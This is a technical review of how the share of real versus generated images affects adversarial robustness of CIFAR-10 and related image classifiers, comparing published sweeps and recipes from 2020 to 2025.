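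Both tests support the idea that capacity can partly make up for unrealistic training images. The exact gap may not carry over to photographs, because BigGAN images are unusually easy to classify robustly. In a separate experiment, a WRN-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues trained only on BigGAN images reached about 95% robust accuracy on new BigGAN images but only 43.34% on the CIFAR-10 test set. They suggest that BigGAN images are easy because their diversity is low. Adding whole classes is also a coarse way to vary coverage, since a classifier trained only on blurs of frogs has seen no realistic frogs at all.

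### Classifier size and the real fraction

These results suggest that the best real fraction depends on the classifier as well as the generator. With unrealistic samples, a small classifier should need a higher α, because it cannot fit them without losing accuracy on realistic images. A large classifier can fit both, so it should tolerate a lower α. Gowal and colleagues state in their conference slides that either the generator must make realistic images or the robust classifier must have enough capacity.

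An experiment on ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger, suggests the same. Gowal and colleagues fixed α at 0.8, added five million diffusion images and trained for 200 epochs against changes of up to 4/255. The large ResNet-152 gained 0.86 points of robust accuracy, from 44.44% to 45.30%, and the smaller ResNet-50 gained 0.18, from 42.57% to 42.75%. Both gains are small, and without repeated runs the difference between them could be noise. On CIFAR-10, where the diffusion images are more realistic than the blurs, model size made little difference to the gain, which was 6.29 points for WRN-28-10 and 6.44 for WRN-70-16.

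None of these experiments measures how the best α changes with classifier size. Gowal and colleagues ran the Gaussian sweep only on WRN-28-10, and the ImageNet comparison used a single fraction. Repeating the sweep with the same blurs on ResNet-18 and WRN-70-16 would test the prediction that the best α is above 80% real for the small classifier and below 80% for the large one.

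## Four image generators on CIFAR-10, 2021

In 2021, Rebuffi et al. and Gowal et al. varied the fraction of real images in training batches, using four generators that make recognisable pictures. The best generator, the diffusion model DDPM, raised robust accuracy by 6.29 points. A classifier trained only on DDPM images was more robust than one trained only on real images, but mixing in some real images still helped.

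### The generators and the sweep

StyleGAN2, like BigGAN, is a generative adversarial network (GAN). VDVAE, a "very deep" variational autoencoder, learns to turn images into codes and codes back into images, then makes new images by decoding random codes. All four generators learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set.

Gowal and colleagues collected a million images from each generator, 100,000 for each class. For BigGAN and VDVAE, they generated five million and kept those that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They did not filter the StyleGAN2 and DDPM images this way, so the comparison between generators is partly a comparison between selection methods.

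Rebuffi and colleagues published the sweeps for VDVAE, BigGAN and DDPM in March 2021, and the later paper added StyleGAN2. In every sweep, the classifier was a WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES in batches of 1,024, and α ranged from 0 to 1. As in the 2020 sweep, each score comes from the better of two runs, which differed by 0.12 points on average.

| Generated images | FID | Best robust accuracy | Gain over real images alone (points) | Largest gain in clean accuracy (points) |
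|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% | – | – |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% | 1.07 | none |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% | 1.55 | 1.27 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% | 3.73 | 3.45 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% | 6.29 | 2.05 |

The gains from StyleGAN2 and DDPM are far larger than the ±0.39 points of variation between runs. BigGAN's gain is about four times that variation and is probably real too. VDVAE's gain is less certain because it is the highest point of a sweep and beats the blurred Gaussian samples by only 0.14 points, even though VDVAE has a much better FID (26 versus 118). Rebuffi and colleagues call the BigGAN and VDVAE gains small but significant, while Gowal and colleagues report the same accuracies and call only the StyleGAN2 and DDPM gains significant.

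The generators rank differently on clean accuracy. StyleGAN2 images raised it by up to 3.45 points, more than DDPM images did, although their gain in robust accuracy was only about 60% as large. These clean gains are the largest in each sweep and may not occur at the fraction that is best for robustness. The DDPM classifier with 60.73% robust accuracy had 85.97% clean accuracy, 1.65 points above the 84.32% of the classifier without generated images. This gain is 0.4 points below the largest for DDPM images, which therefore came at another fraction, though a difference that small could be noise.

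Web photographs still worked better than DDPM images. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 63.05% robust and 89.42% clean accuracy with the same classifier, using 500,000 of Carmon's photographs and α at 0.3. A million DDPM images gave about three quarters of the photographs' gain in robust accuracy and a third of their gain in clean accuracy.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on the test set late in training while it keeps rising on the training set. Rebuffi and colleagues tuned α for each generator and then tracked robust accuracy through training. Only the DDPM images prevented the fall in robust test accuracy, which still occurred with BigGAN and VDVAE images.

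### Generated images alone

Comparing the best mixture with training on generated images alone shows how much the real images contribute. Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers on only generated images (α = 0) from DDPM and BigGAN, varying the number of images up to a million. More images generally made the classifier more robust. The table uses the results for a million images.

| | BigGAN | DDPM |
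|---|---|---|
| Generated images alone | 43.34% | 58.43% |
| Real images alone | 54.44% | 54.44% |
| Best mixture | 55.99% | 60.73% |
| Gain from adding real images to generated ones | 12.65 points | 2.30 points |
| Gain from adding generated images to real ones | 1.55 points | 6.29 points |

A classifier trained on BigGAN images is much less robust without real images in the mix. With DDPM, training on generated images alone gives robust accuracy 3.99 points higher than training on real images alone. Gowal and colleagues explain this by assuming that DDPM produces a much larger number of varied, high-quality images than the 50,000 real ones it was trained on. Adding those real images to the generated ones still raises robust accuracy by another 2.30 points, well above the noise.

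The classifier trained only on DDPM images also did better on new DDPM images than on CIFAR-10, but only by 5.74 points, compared with more than 50 for BigGAN. DDPM images therefore still differ somewhat from real ones, or are easier to classify under attack.

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, found much the same for DDPM with a smaller classifier. Their ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy when trained on a million DDPM images and 48.7% when trained on the real images. They also tested six GANs, which all produced lower robust accuracy than the real images. StyleGAN came closest, at 45.0%, and a version of BigGAN did worst, at 32.4%.

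Wrong labels may explain part of the 2.30 points, since real images come with correct labels and DDPM images with pseudo-labels. To test the effect of labels, Gowal and colleagues replaced their labeler, which is right on 95.68% of test images, with one that is right on only 74.47%. A WRN-28-10 trained with the worse labels still reached 58.15% robust accuracy. They do not give the fraction of real images used in this test. If they used the best fraction, the 21-point drop in labeler accuracy lowered robust accuracy by 2.58 points. At that rate, raising labeler accuracy by the remaining 4 points to 100% would add perhaps half a point.

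Pseudo-labels could be less reliable on generated images than on test images. Sehwag and colleagues labeled DDPM images with three classifiers, each at least 98.5% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set, and the labels differed for up to 10% of the images. Some of these images were so poor that a person would also struggle to label them. Discarding the doubtful images raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

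### The best real fraction for each generator

Gowal and colleagues state that the best α differs between the four generators, but neither they nor Rebuffi and colleagues give the values in their text. The papers plot each sweep as a curve and print only the height of its peak.

For DDPM, the best value is almost certainly 0.3. Rebuffi and colleagues used 0.3 unless they stated otherwise, and the DDPM classifier in their main results has the same 60.73% robust accuracy as the peak of the sweep.

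A classifier trained only on BigGAN images scores 11.10 points lower than one trained on real images, while one trained only on DDPM images scores 3.99 points higher. The best BigGAN mixture therefore probably contains a larger share of real images than the best DDPM mixture. The same is likely true of VDVAE, whose images have a worse FID and helped less.

The firmest comparison is between DDPM and the blurred Gaussian samples, because Gowal and colleagues state that the blurred samples worked best at an α of 0.8. Both sets contained a million images and the classifier was the same, so the number of images cannot explain why the best α fell to 0.3 for DDPM. The likely cause is image quality. The sweeps do not show how steadily the best α falls between these two extremes.

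The best α should depend on how realistic the generated images are and how much they add to the training set, and Gowal and colleagues tried to measure both.

### Measuring complementarity and coverage

Complementarity means that generated images come from the same distribution as the training set without duplicating it. Gowal and colleagues estimated complementarity and coverage with the same nearest-neighbour comparisons they used for the blurred Gaussian samples.

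The image-recognition network Inception turned each image into 2,048 numbers that describe its content, and principal component analysis reduced these to 100. The distance between two images is the distance between their lists of 100 numbers.

Ideally, complementary images would have a third of their closest matches in each group. Copies of training images would almost always match the training set. Images that are unrealistic or too similar to each other would mostly match other generated images.

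Even a perfect generator would have coverage well below 100%, because several generated images often share the same closest match. The practical maximum is about 52%, the share of the test set that real training images cover.

| Generator | Closest match is a training image | Closest match is a test image | Closest match is another generated image | Training images covered | Test images covered |
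|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 34.20% | 33.76% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 38.86% | 39.06% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 50.16% | 48.29% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.07% | 49.10% |

These measures detect problems that FID misses. A generator that memorised the training set would have an almost perfect FID but produce no new images. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, has a milder form of this problem. Its images have an FID of 7.71, better than BigGAN's, but 90.34% of them are closest to a training image and only 3.91% to a test image.

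The generators rank in the same order by robust accuracy as they do by test coverage or by the share of their images that match other generated images, but the sizes of the differences do not correspond. From BigGAN to StyleGAN2, that share falls by 25.6 points and robust accuracy rises by 2.18 points. From StyleGAN2 to DDPM, the share falls by only 3.1 points, yet robust accuracy rises by 2.56 points. Gowal and colleagues warn that distances between Inception features are inaccurate and that readers should treat the figures with caution.

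Carmon's web photographs are a useful comparison because their best α was also 0.3. The 2021 papers repeated the complementarity test with LPIPS features, which come from a different network. In this test, the closest match was a training image for 30.12% of the photographs, a test image for 29.20% and another photograph for 40.68%. The corresponding shares for DDPM images were 31.20%, 26.39% and 42.41%. The FIDs are also close, at 2.80 for the photographs and 3.15 for DDPM.

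By these measures, the photographs and the DDPM images are about equally far from CIFAR-10, and they have the same best α. This fits the idea that the best α depends mainly on how close the added images are to the real ones. But half as many photographs gave 2.32 points more robust accuracy, so the measures don't capture something that makes photographs more useful. Photographs may help more because they show objects that CIFAR-10 does not contain, while DDPM learned only from CIFAR-10.

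### Why StyleGAN2 images helped less than DDPM images

StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM (2.57 against 3.15), but robust accuracy was 2.56 points lower with its images. Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 slightly memorised the training set. More of its images lie closest to a training image (28.13%) than to a test image (27.22%), and they cover more of the training set than of the test set.

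This evidence is weak. The first difference is 91 images out of 10,000, and chance alone would often produce a difference of about 75. The 1.87-point difference in coverage is harder to attribute to chance. But with LPIPS features, DDPM's images match training images more often than test images, by 4.81 points. If such a difference indicated harmful memorisation, it should have been accompanied by worse results for DDPM too.

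Sehwag and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation, based on how easily a classifier can tell generated images from real ones. A tiny network with two convolutional layers did so with 94.3% accuracy for StyleGAN but only 59.1% for DDPM, where guessing would give 50%. StyleGAN images evidently carry traces that even a very simple network can find. (This StyleGAN was a slightly different version, with an FID of 2.92.)

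Larger networks can detect the images of any generator. A ResNet-18 recognised DDPM images with 98.3% accuracy and those of the six GANs with at least 99.6%, so its accuracy says little about which images are closer to real ones. Sehwag and colleagues therefore made the task harder by letting an attack alter both kinds of image within a limit ε. They trained a separate network at each of several limits and measured how quickly its accuracy fell towards 50% as ε grew. Their score, ARC, is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line:

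ARC = ∫ ( accuracy under attack at limit ε − ½ ) dε, from ε = 0 upwards

A low ARC means that small changes can make generated and real images indistinguishable. DDPM scored 0.06, StyleGAN 0.32 and the other five generators between 1.09 and 1.55. Ranking all seven by ARC gave the same order as ranking them by the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained only on each one's images. Ranking by FID put StyleGAN first and misplaced the generators by an average of 1.7 places.

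ARC is a natural measure for adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to be stable within a small distance of each training image. If a generated image lies within that distance of a real one, stability around the generated image should help with the real one. FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and doesn't measure this. Still, a match in the ranking of seven generators is only a correlation. It shows that StyleGAN images are further from real ones in the way that matters for adversarial training, but it doesn't identify which of their features does the harm.

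Quality also varies among the images of a single generator. Sehwag and colleagues sorted six million DDPM images by how real a network trained in this way rated them, divided them into ten groups and trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the real images. Robust accuracy differed by up to 4 points between the best and worst groups. Selecting the best ten million images out of fifteen million raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points over a random selection.

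### Two descriptions of the same result

The two 2021 papers give the same accuracy for DDPM but describe the experiment differently. Rebuffi and colleagues generated five million DDPM images and kept the million that the ordinary classifier scored highest, a set with an FID of 6.84. They trained for 800 epochs. Gowal and colleagues drew images until they had 100,000 for each class, without further filtering. They report an FID of 3.15 and 400 epochs of training. The earlier workshop version by Gowal and colleagues agrees with Rebuffi's description.

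Filtering the generated images to keep only those easiest for a classifier seems to make the set less varied. In the complementarity test with LPIPS features, 58.05% of the filtered images lie closest to another generated image, compared with 42.41% of the unfiltered ones.

Yet both papers report 60.73% robust and 85.97% clean accuracy for WRN-28-10, and 63.58% and 86.94% for WRN-70-16. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to match on all four figures to the second decimal, though a single match could be a coincidence. Rebuffi's WRN-28-10 with DDPM images and CutMix also scored 60.73% under attack, but its clean accuracy was 87.33%. The two papers almost certainly report the same classifiers, so at least one paper's description of them must be wrong.

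The result is therefore a single measurement from the better of two training runs. It is also unclear whether 0.3 is the best fraction for DDPM images with an FID of 3.15 or for a less varied selection with an FID of 6.84. The training length matters less here because it does not change the balance between real and generated images.

### Equal numbers with unequal weights

Sehwag and colleagues filled half of each batch with real images and half with generated ones. In the loss, they gave the real half a weight γ of 0.4 and the generated half a weight of 0.6.

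The real share of each batch, α, was 0.5 by count and 0.4 by weight, so each real image had two thirds of the influence of a generated one. Uesato and colleagues had similarly separated count from weight with web photographs.

The equal split doubled the training time because each epoch included 50,000 generated images in addition to all 50,000 real ones. Over 200 epochs, each real image appeared 200 times and each of the ten million DDPM images appeared about once. With the weights applied, a real image counted about 133 times as much as a generated one.

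To choose γ, Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with DDPM images at ten values between 0 and 1, and 0.4 gave the best clean and robust accuracy. The difference from the other two papers' 0.3 matters little, since neighbouring fractions gave very similar results in the 2020 sweep. With γ at 0.4 and selected DDPM images, robust accuracy rose from 48.7% to 55.7% for ResNet-18 and from 53.1% to 60.6% for WRN-34-10, a network somewhat larger than WRN-28-10. Clean accuracy rose by 2.6 and 2.1 points respectively.

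The two groups got opposite results with StyleGAN images. Sehwag and colleagues saw the robust accuracy of WRN-34-10 fall from 53.1% to 52.5%, while Gowal and colleagues gained 3.73 points from StyleGAN2. The real fraction could explain much of this difference. Gowal's team tuned it for each generator, whereas Sehwag's team tuned γ on DDPM images and reported no separate search for StyleGAN. If StyleGAN images need a larger real share, a weight of 0.4 would make them look worse than they are. The experiments also differ in the version of StyleGAN, the number of images and the classifier, so this explanation remains untested. Repeating the StyleGAN run at several values of γ would be an easy way to check it.

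### The run with 100 million images

Gowal and colleagues trained their strongest classifiers on 100 million DDPM images for 2,000 epochs. WRN-70-16 reached 66.10% robust and 88.74% clean accuracy, and WRN-28-10 reached 63.38% and 87.50%. Robust accuracy was 2.52 points higher for the larger network and 2.65 points higher for the smaller one than when they were trained with a million images. The 66.10% slightly exceeds the 65.88% that the same architecture had reached with web photographs in 2020, although Rebuffi and colleagues got 66.56% by combining photographs with CutMix.

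Gowal and colleagues do not state the real fraction, α, for these runs. The default of 0.3 is a reasonable guess, but nothing in the paper confirms it. The size of the generated set doesn't help to infer α either. A run of 2,000 epochs uses exactly 100 million images, so the set was large enough to avoid repeating any generated image at any α. At 0.3, training would use 70 million generated images once each and every real image 600 times.

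The run also combined a hundred times as many generated images with five times as much training. It shows that the recipe keeps improving at a larger scale, but not how much of the improvement comes from the extra images, or whether the best fraction of real images is smaller when the generated set is larger.

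## EDM images on CIFAR-10: 0.3 with one million, 0.2 with more

In 2023, Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with the newer diffusion model EDM and kept almost everything else in Rebuffi's recipe. With a million generated images, the best real fraction (α) was again 0.3. For larger sets they used 0.2. Later recipes build on their recipe. The published evidence for 0.2 on CIFAR-10 is six training runs, whose differences could be due to chance.

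### A better generator, the same best fraction

EDM images are closer to CIFAR-10 than DDPM images are. Those that Wang and colleagues used have an FID of 1.82, compared with the 3.28 they report for the DDPM images in earlier recipes (Gowal and colleagues reported 3.15 for theirs). Trained for 800 epochs in batches of 1,024, a WRN-28-10 with a million EDM images reached 63.96% robust and 91.43% clean accuracy. Rebuffi and colleagues had reached 60.73% and 87.33% using DDPM images and CutMix, with the same batch size and number of epochs. The EDM model's robust accuracy also exceeds the 63.05% that Rebuffi and colleagues got with half a million web photographs. Some of the gain probably comes from EDM's use of class labels, since a version without them scored 0.90 points lower in shorter runs.

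Wang and colleagues then trained WRN-28-10 classifiers with a million EDM images at real fractions from 0 to 1. Clean and robust accuracy both peaked at 0.3. They plotted the results without giving the values, but other experiments in the same paper indicate roughly what they were. Five runs with a million images at a real fraction of 0.3 averaged 63.35% robust accuracy, and a classifier trained without generated images reached 54.37%. Training on generated images alone gave better results than training on real images alone, so its robust accuracy was probably between those two figures. With DDPM images alone, robust accuracy was 58.43%.

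The best α stayed at 0.3 even though the FID fell by about 45%. In the earlier sweeps, switching from blurred Gaussian samples to DDPM images had lowered the best α from 0.8 to 0.3. Once a generator is as good as DDPM, further improvements may have little effect on the best α, or the effect may be too small for a sweep of single runs to detect.

In another test, Wang and colleagues made EDM's images worse by reducing the number of denoising steps. They kept α at 0.3 and the number of images at a million. Twenty steps gave the best FID and 63.35% robust accuracy. With ten steps, the FID was 2.48 and robust accuracy 62.81%. With five steps, the FID rose to 35.54 and robust accuracy fell to about 57%. (The printed AutoAttack score for five steps is 57.78%, but a weaker PGD attack gave 57.33%. A robust image has to survive both, so the true figure is at most 57.33%.)

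The five-step images still added almost 3 points to the result without generated images. They also did better than BigGAN images, which gave 55.99% at their best α despite a much lower FID of 13.78. FID alone is therefore probably not enough to predict how many real images a batch needs. The five-step images might have done better with a larger real share, but Wang and colleagues did not retune α for them.

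### 0.2 against 0.3 with five million images

With five million EDM images, Wang and colleagues compared only two fractions. They trained a WRN-28-10 with each fraction under three combinations of batch size and training length.

| Batch size | Epochs | Clean, α = 0.2 | Clean, α = 0.3 | Robust, α = 0.2 | Robust, α = 0.3 | Robust gain from 0.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 400 | 91.15% | 91.07% | 64.25% | 64.05% | 0.20 |
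| 1,024 | 800 | 91.87% | 91.72% | 65.53% | 65.40% | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 1,600 | 92.16% | 91.88% | 66.34% | 66.29% | 0.05 |

Wang and colleagues describe the results for 0.2 as consistently better. They are better in every row, but the differences are tiny. The test set has 10,000 images, so 0.20 points is a net difference of 20 images, and 0.05 points is five.

The five repeated runs with a million images had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If runs with five million images vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.12, or about 0.17 points. Only the gap in the first row is slightly larger than that.

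Across the three comparisons, 0.2 beats 0.3 by an average of 0.13 points, with a standard error of 0.17 ÷ √3, or about 0.10. If the two fractions were equally good, 0.2 would come out ahead by at least this much about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.07 points to a gain of 0.32.

Clean accuracy is higher at 0.2 by 0.08, 0.15 and 0.28 points. The average difference, 0.17 points, is about 1.4 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.3 for robust accuracy. The clean accuracy results add less support than a new experiment would, because both measures come from the same six classifiers.

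These calculations use a standard deviation of 0.12 points, which comes from only five runs of one configuration. As a rough check, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) later ran four CIFAR-10 configurations with generated images three times each in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. The standard deviations in robust accuracy ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 points, and pooling them gives about 0.10. Using 0.10 instead of 0.12 would strengthen the case for 0.2 only slightly.

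Settling the question would take many more runs. An experimenter would need about 14 classifiers at each fraction to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.13 points. At Wang's training speed, one 400-epoch run takes 23 hours on four A100 processors, so all 28 would take almost four weeks.

The choice of fraction has too little effect for most researchers to devote that much computation to it. At α = 0.2, moving from the first row of the table to the last raises robust accuracy by 2.09 points, more than ten times the largest gap between the fractions. An unstated difference in training length also seems to have mattered more than the fraction. In a separate test of batch sizes, Wang and colleagues report 65.21% for five million images in batches of 512, about a point above both scores in the first row. The default for that test was 400 epochs, but the results look more like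 those of 800.

### Do more generated images call for fewer real ones?

The two recommended values suggest that the best real fraction falls as the generated set grows. A plausible reason is that images from a larger set are repeated less often. With α at 0.3, each generated image appears about 14 times in 400 epochs if the set has one million images, and fewer than three times if it has five million. If the classifier learns more from a new image than from a repeated one, each generated image in the batch becomes more useful as the set grows.

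This explanation suggests that the advantage of 0.2 should shrink in longer runs, because they repeat the generated images more often. Over 1,600 epochs at α = 0.2, each of the five million generated images appears about 13 times, nearly as often as in the shorter run with one million. The gap in robust accuracy does shrink, from 0.20 to 0.05 points, but the gap in clean accuracy grows, and noise could account for both changes. Longer runs also repeat the real images more often, which could favor a low α.

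For the best fraction to depend on the number of images, 0.3 would have to beat 0.2 with one million images and lose to it with five million. The evidence that 0.3 loses with five million is weak. Wang and colleagues do not report the margin by which 0.3 won with one million. In the 2020 sweep with web photographs, the scores at 0.2 and 0.3 differed by only 0.23 points.

Wang and colleagues also filtered the set of one million images but not the larger sets. Training with an unfiltered set could require fewer real images because the set is more varied, or more real images because more of the generated ones are badly formed. The apparent shift from 0.3 to 0.2 could therefore come from filtering, the number of images, both, or chance. Repeating the sweep with a random million unfiltered images would separate the effect of filtering from that of the number of images.

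There is also no comparison below 0.2, so even if 0.2 really is better than 0.3 with five million images, the best value could be 0.15, 0.1 or lower. With a million images at α = 0.3, each real image has 8.6 times the weight of a generated one. Keeping that relative weight with five million would require an α of about 0.08. Nothing shows that the relative weight should stay constant, but the calculation is one reason to test lower fractions.

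### The number of images at a fixed fraction

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images from 50,000 to 50 million. They appear to have kept α at 0.3 throughout, even for set sizes where their own rule gives 0.2. The stated default for these experiments is 0.3, and the robust accuracy (64.05%) and PGD score for five million images both match the 0.3 results in the direct comparison.

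| Generated images | Robust accuracy at α = 0.3 | Relative weight of a real image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | – |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 0.86 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 1.7 |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 4.3 |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 8.6 |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 43 |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 86 |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 171 |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 429 |

All these classifiers are WRN-28-10s trained for 400 epochs in batches of 512. The first million images add 8.98 points and the next 49 million only 1.18. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the classifier's limited capacity, but the short runs also contribute. Wang and colleagues drew images with replacement, so a run would use only about 12 million different images from the largest set and about 10 million from the set of 20 million.

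A fixed α is questionable for the smallest sets. With 50,000 generated images, a real image counts less than half as much as a generated one, although it is more realistic and certain to have the right label. A higher α might well raise the score of 55.71%, and part of the steep rise from 50,000 to 500,000 images could be due to a poor choice of α at the low end. If the best α depends on the number of generated images, the effect should be clearest with small sets, which are easy to test because they need little sampling.

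Every run in the table with generated images uses each real image 120 times. With 50,000 generated images, robust accuracy falls by 6.86 points between the best epoch and the last, a clear case of robust overfitting. With 500,000 or more, the fall almost disappears. Repeating the real images this often is evidently harmless when the other 70% of the batch is varied enough.

Wang and colleagues trained their strongest classifier, a WRN-70-16, with 50 million generated images and α = 0.2. It reached 70.69% robust and 93.25% clean accuracy after 2,000 epochs. The best earlier result with generated images was 66.10% robust accuracy, using 100 million DDPM samples. The classifier had seven times as many parameters as the one used to compare fractions, and the generated set was ten times as large. If a lower α works for larger classifiers, as Gowal and colleagues' theory implies, 0.2 may have been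 too high for this run.

### One real image in eight: the 2024 scaling recipe

The strongest CIFAR-10 recipe considered here uses an even smaller share of real images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) mixed one CIFAR-10 image with every seven generated ones, so α was 0.125. Their WRN-94-16 reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

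They took the generated images from three sources: EDM, the related model PFGM++, and discriminator guidance, which steers a diffusion model towards more realistic images. Each source supplied 100 million images, with FIDs between 1.65 and 1.82. Training used 500 million images, counting repeats. At α = 0.125, each real image appeared about 1,250 times and each generated one about 1.5 times, so a real image had roughly 860 times the weight of a generated one.

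Bartoldson and colleagues added real images to raise the quality of the training data. Their scaling laws help to explain why quality matters even with an almost unlimited supply of generated images. To derive the laws, they trained classifiers of eight sizes on generated images alone, varying the number of images and their FID. One of the formulas they fitted to the results is

loss = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

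N is the number of parameters in the classifier and D is the number of training images. A, a and b are constants, while B and E depend on the FID. A larger classifier reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither reduces E. The fitted E is 0.56 for PFGM++ images, with an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for hypothetical images with an FID of zero. According to this formula, more images of the same quality can't close that gap. Real images might close part of it, although there are only 50,000 of them and the formula assumes unlimited perfect data.

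All the runs used to derive the formula had α = 0, so it can't predict the best mixture. The choice of 0.125 may be one of convenience, since it puts exactly 256 real images in a batch of 2,048. The main text doesn't compare it with any other mixture of real and generated images.

One classifier in the same paper trained entirely on generated images and reached 71.7% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy. It did better than Wang's record classifier, which had real images in every batch. This is the best evidence that the real fraction matters less when good generated images are plentiful, but the two recipes differ in which generated images they used and how many, as well as in α. Measuring what real images would have added requires training the same classifier for equally long on a mixture of real and generated images. The 2.01-point gap between 71.7% and 73.71% does not measure this, because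 the higher score comes from the largest training run in the paper.

Bartoldson and colleagues also found that the best use of extra computation depends on image quality. With good images, the ideal classifier size and number of images grow at similar rates. With the five-step EDM images, the ideal classifier size grows much faster, roughly as the 0.73 power of computation, compared with the 0.27 power for the number of images. This fits the earlier finding, from blurred Gaussian samples, that larger classifiers handled unrealistic images better.

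### A sweep with 200,000 selected images

In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) instead tried to use fewer generated images. They started with a million DDPM images and looked for those near a decision boundary, where a small change is most likely to alter the classifier's prediction.

Their best method clusters the images by the internal features of an ordinary classifier, then picks images that are almost equally far from the two nearest cluster centres. Choosing only these images risks overfitting to the boundary, so the selection contained 40% such images and 60% random ones. With 200,000 images chosen this way, a WRN-28-10 reached 57.2% robust accuracy, compared with 54.2% for 200,000 random images and 58.4% for the full million. Training took about 15 hours with the selected images and 57 with the full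 million.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the real fraction with the selected 200,000 images and chose 0.3. Like Wang and colleagues, they published the sweep as a curve. They call the setting a ratio of extra to original data, which would reverse its meaning, but in their loss formula it is the weight on the real images, and a value of 1 gives ordinary adversarial training. The 0.3 therefore almost certainly means 30% real.

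This result doesn't quite fit the idea that a smaller generated set needs a higher proportion of real images. The best α was the same as with Wang's million images, although the set was one-fifth the size. Each real image had only 1.7 times the weight of a generated one, compared with 8.6 times in Wang's case. But the selection method again differed along with the number of images. Wang's filter kept the images that were easiest for a classifier, while Ghosh's method favoured difficult ones. Difficult images may be worth repeating more often, which could offset the effect of having fewer of them.

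### Recipes that inherit Wang's fractions

In other recent work, Huang and colleagues keep Wang's recipe but also use the diffusion model's internal features. They add a loss term that pulls the classifier's features for an attacked image towards the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the original. With 20 million EDM images, this raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 from 67.31% to 67.86%. The gain of 0.55 points is about four times the average difference between α = 0.2 and α = 0.3.

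Huang and colleagues say they followed exactly the same setup as Wang and colleagues for their WRN-28-10 runs. This implies α = 0.3 with one million generated images and 0.2 with 20 million, although they do not state the values. They tuned the strength of the new term and the amount of noise, and tried other sources of features, but they list no test of α. Their best classifier, a vision transformer trained with 50 million generated images, reached 72.03%. Its training follows a different 2025 recipe based on Wang's, so its α is less certain.

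RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, gives each entry's architecture and extra data but not its real fraction. On its CIFAR-100 list, Wang's classifier with 50 million generated images ranks first. The second-ranked entry is a Wang classifier with an operation added after training, so it has the same real fraction as the original. A high rank therefore shows that a fraction works well in a complete recipe, but not that anyone compared it with other fractions.

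The recipes in the table use different classifiers and training lengths, so their robust accuracies do not measure the effect of α.

| Recipe | Classifier | Different generated images | α | Relative weight of a real image | Robust accuracy | How α was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 200,000 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 57.2% | Sweep |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 0.3 | 8.6 | 63.35% | Sweep |
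| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 5 million | 0.2 | 25 | 66.34% | Comparison with 0.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 0.2 (implied) | 100 | 67.86% | Wang's setup |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 0.2 | 250 | 70.69% | Carried over from 5 million |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 0.125 | 857 | 73.71% | No comparison in the main text |

Only the two values of 0.3 in the table come from sweeps, and they are the same despite a fivefold difference in the number of generated images. Researchers chose the lower values for larger sets, so the table's downward trend does not establish that the best real fraction falls as the number of generated images grows. Those choices work well, and the classifier trained without any real images suggests that low fractions do little harm at this scale. A sweep from 0 to 0.3 with at least 20 million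 images, using one classifier and one selection method, would show whether the chosen fractions are also the best.

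## SVHN, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

The real fractions used for SVHN, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet all lie between 0.2 and 0.4, close to those for CIFAR-10. They tend to be lower with better generators, but few of them come from published sweeps.

### Published sweeps and reported settings

Gowal and colleagues varied α on all three datasets, using a million DDPM images and a WRN-28-10. Wang and colleagues state which α they used with EDM images on the same datasets, but they published a sweep only for CIFAR-10. They may have tuned α for the other datasets too, since some of the values depart from their CIFAR-10 rule. Without results for neighbouring fractions, readers can't tell how much the choice mattered.

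As on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues plotted each sweep as a curve and printed only two accuracies, one for the peak and one for real images alone. Wang and colleagues supply the fraction at the peak for SVHN and TinyImageNet. They list the earlier DDPM runs with an α of 0.4 on SVHN and 0.3 on TinyImageNet, and the accuracies of those runs equal the peak accuracies.

For CIFAR-100, the best α is probably 0.3, the default of Rebuffi and colleagues, because their CIFAR-100 classifier has the same robust accuracy as the peak of the sweep. This inference is less secure than the other two. They mention no exception to the default for CIFAR-100, but they mention none for SVHN either, where α was apparently 0.4.

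| Dataset | Generator | FID of the generator | Generated images | α | Robust accuracy | Source of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | None | – | – | 1 | 56.83% | – |
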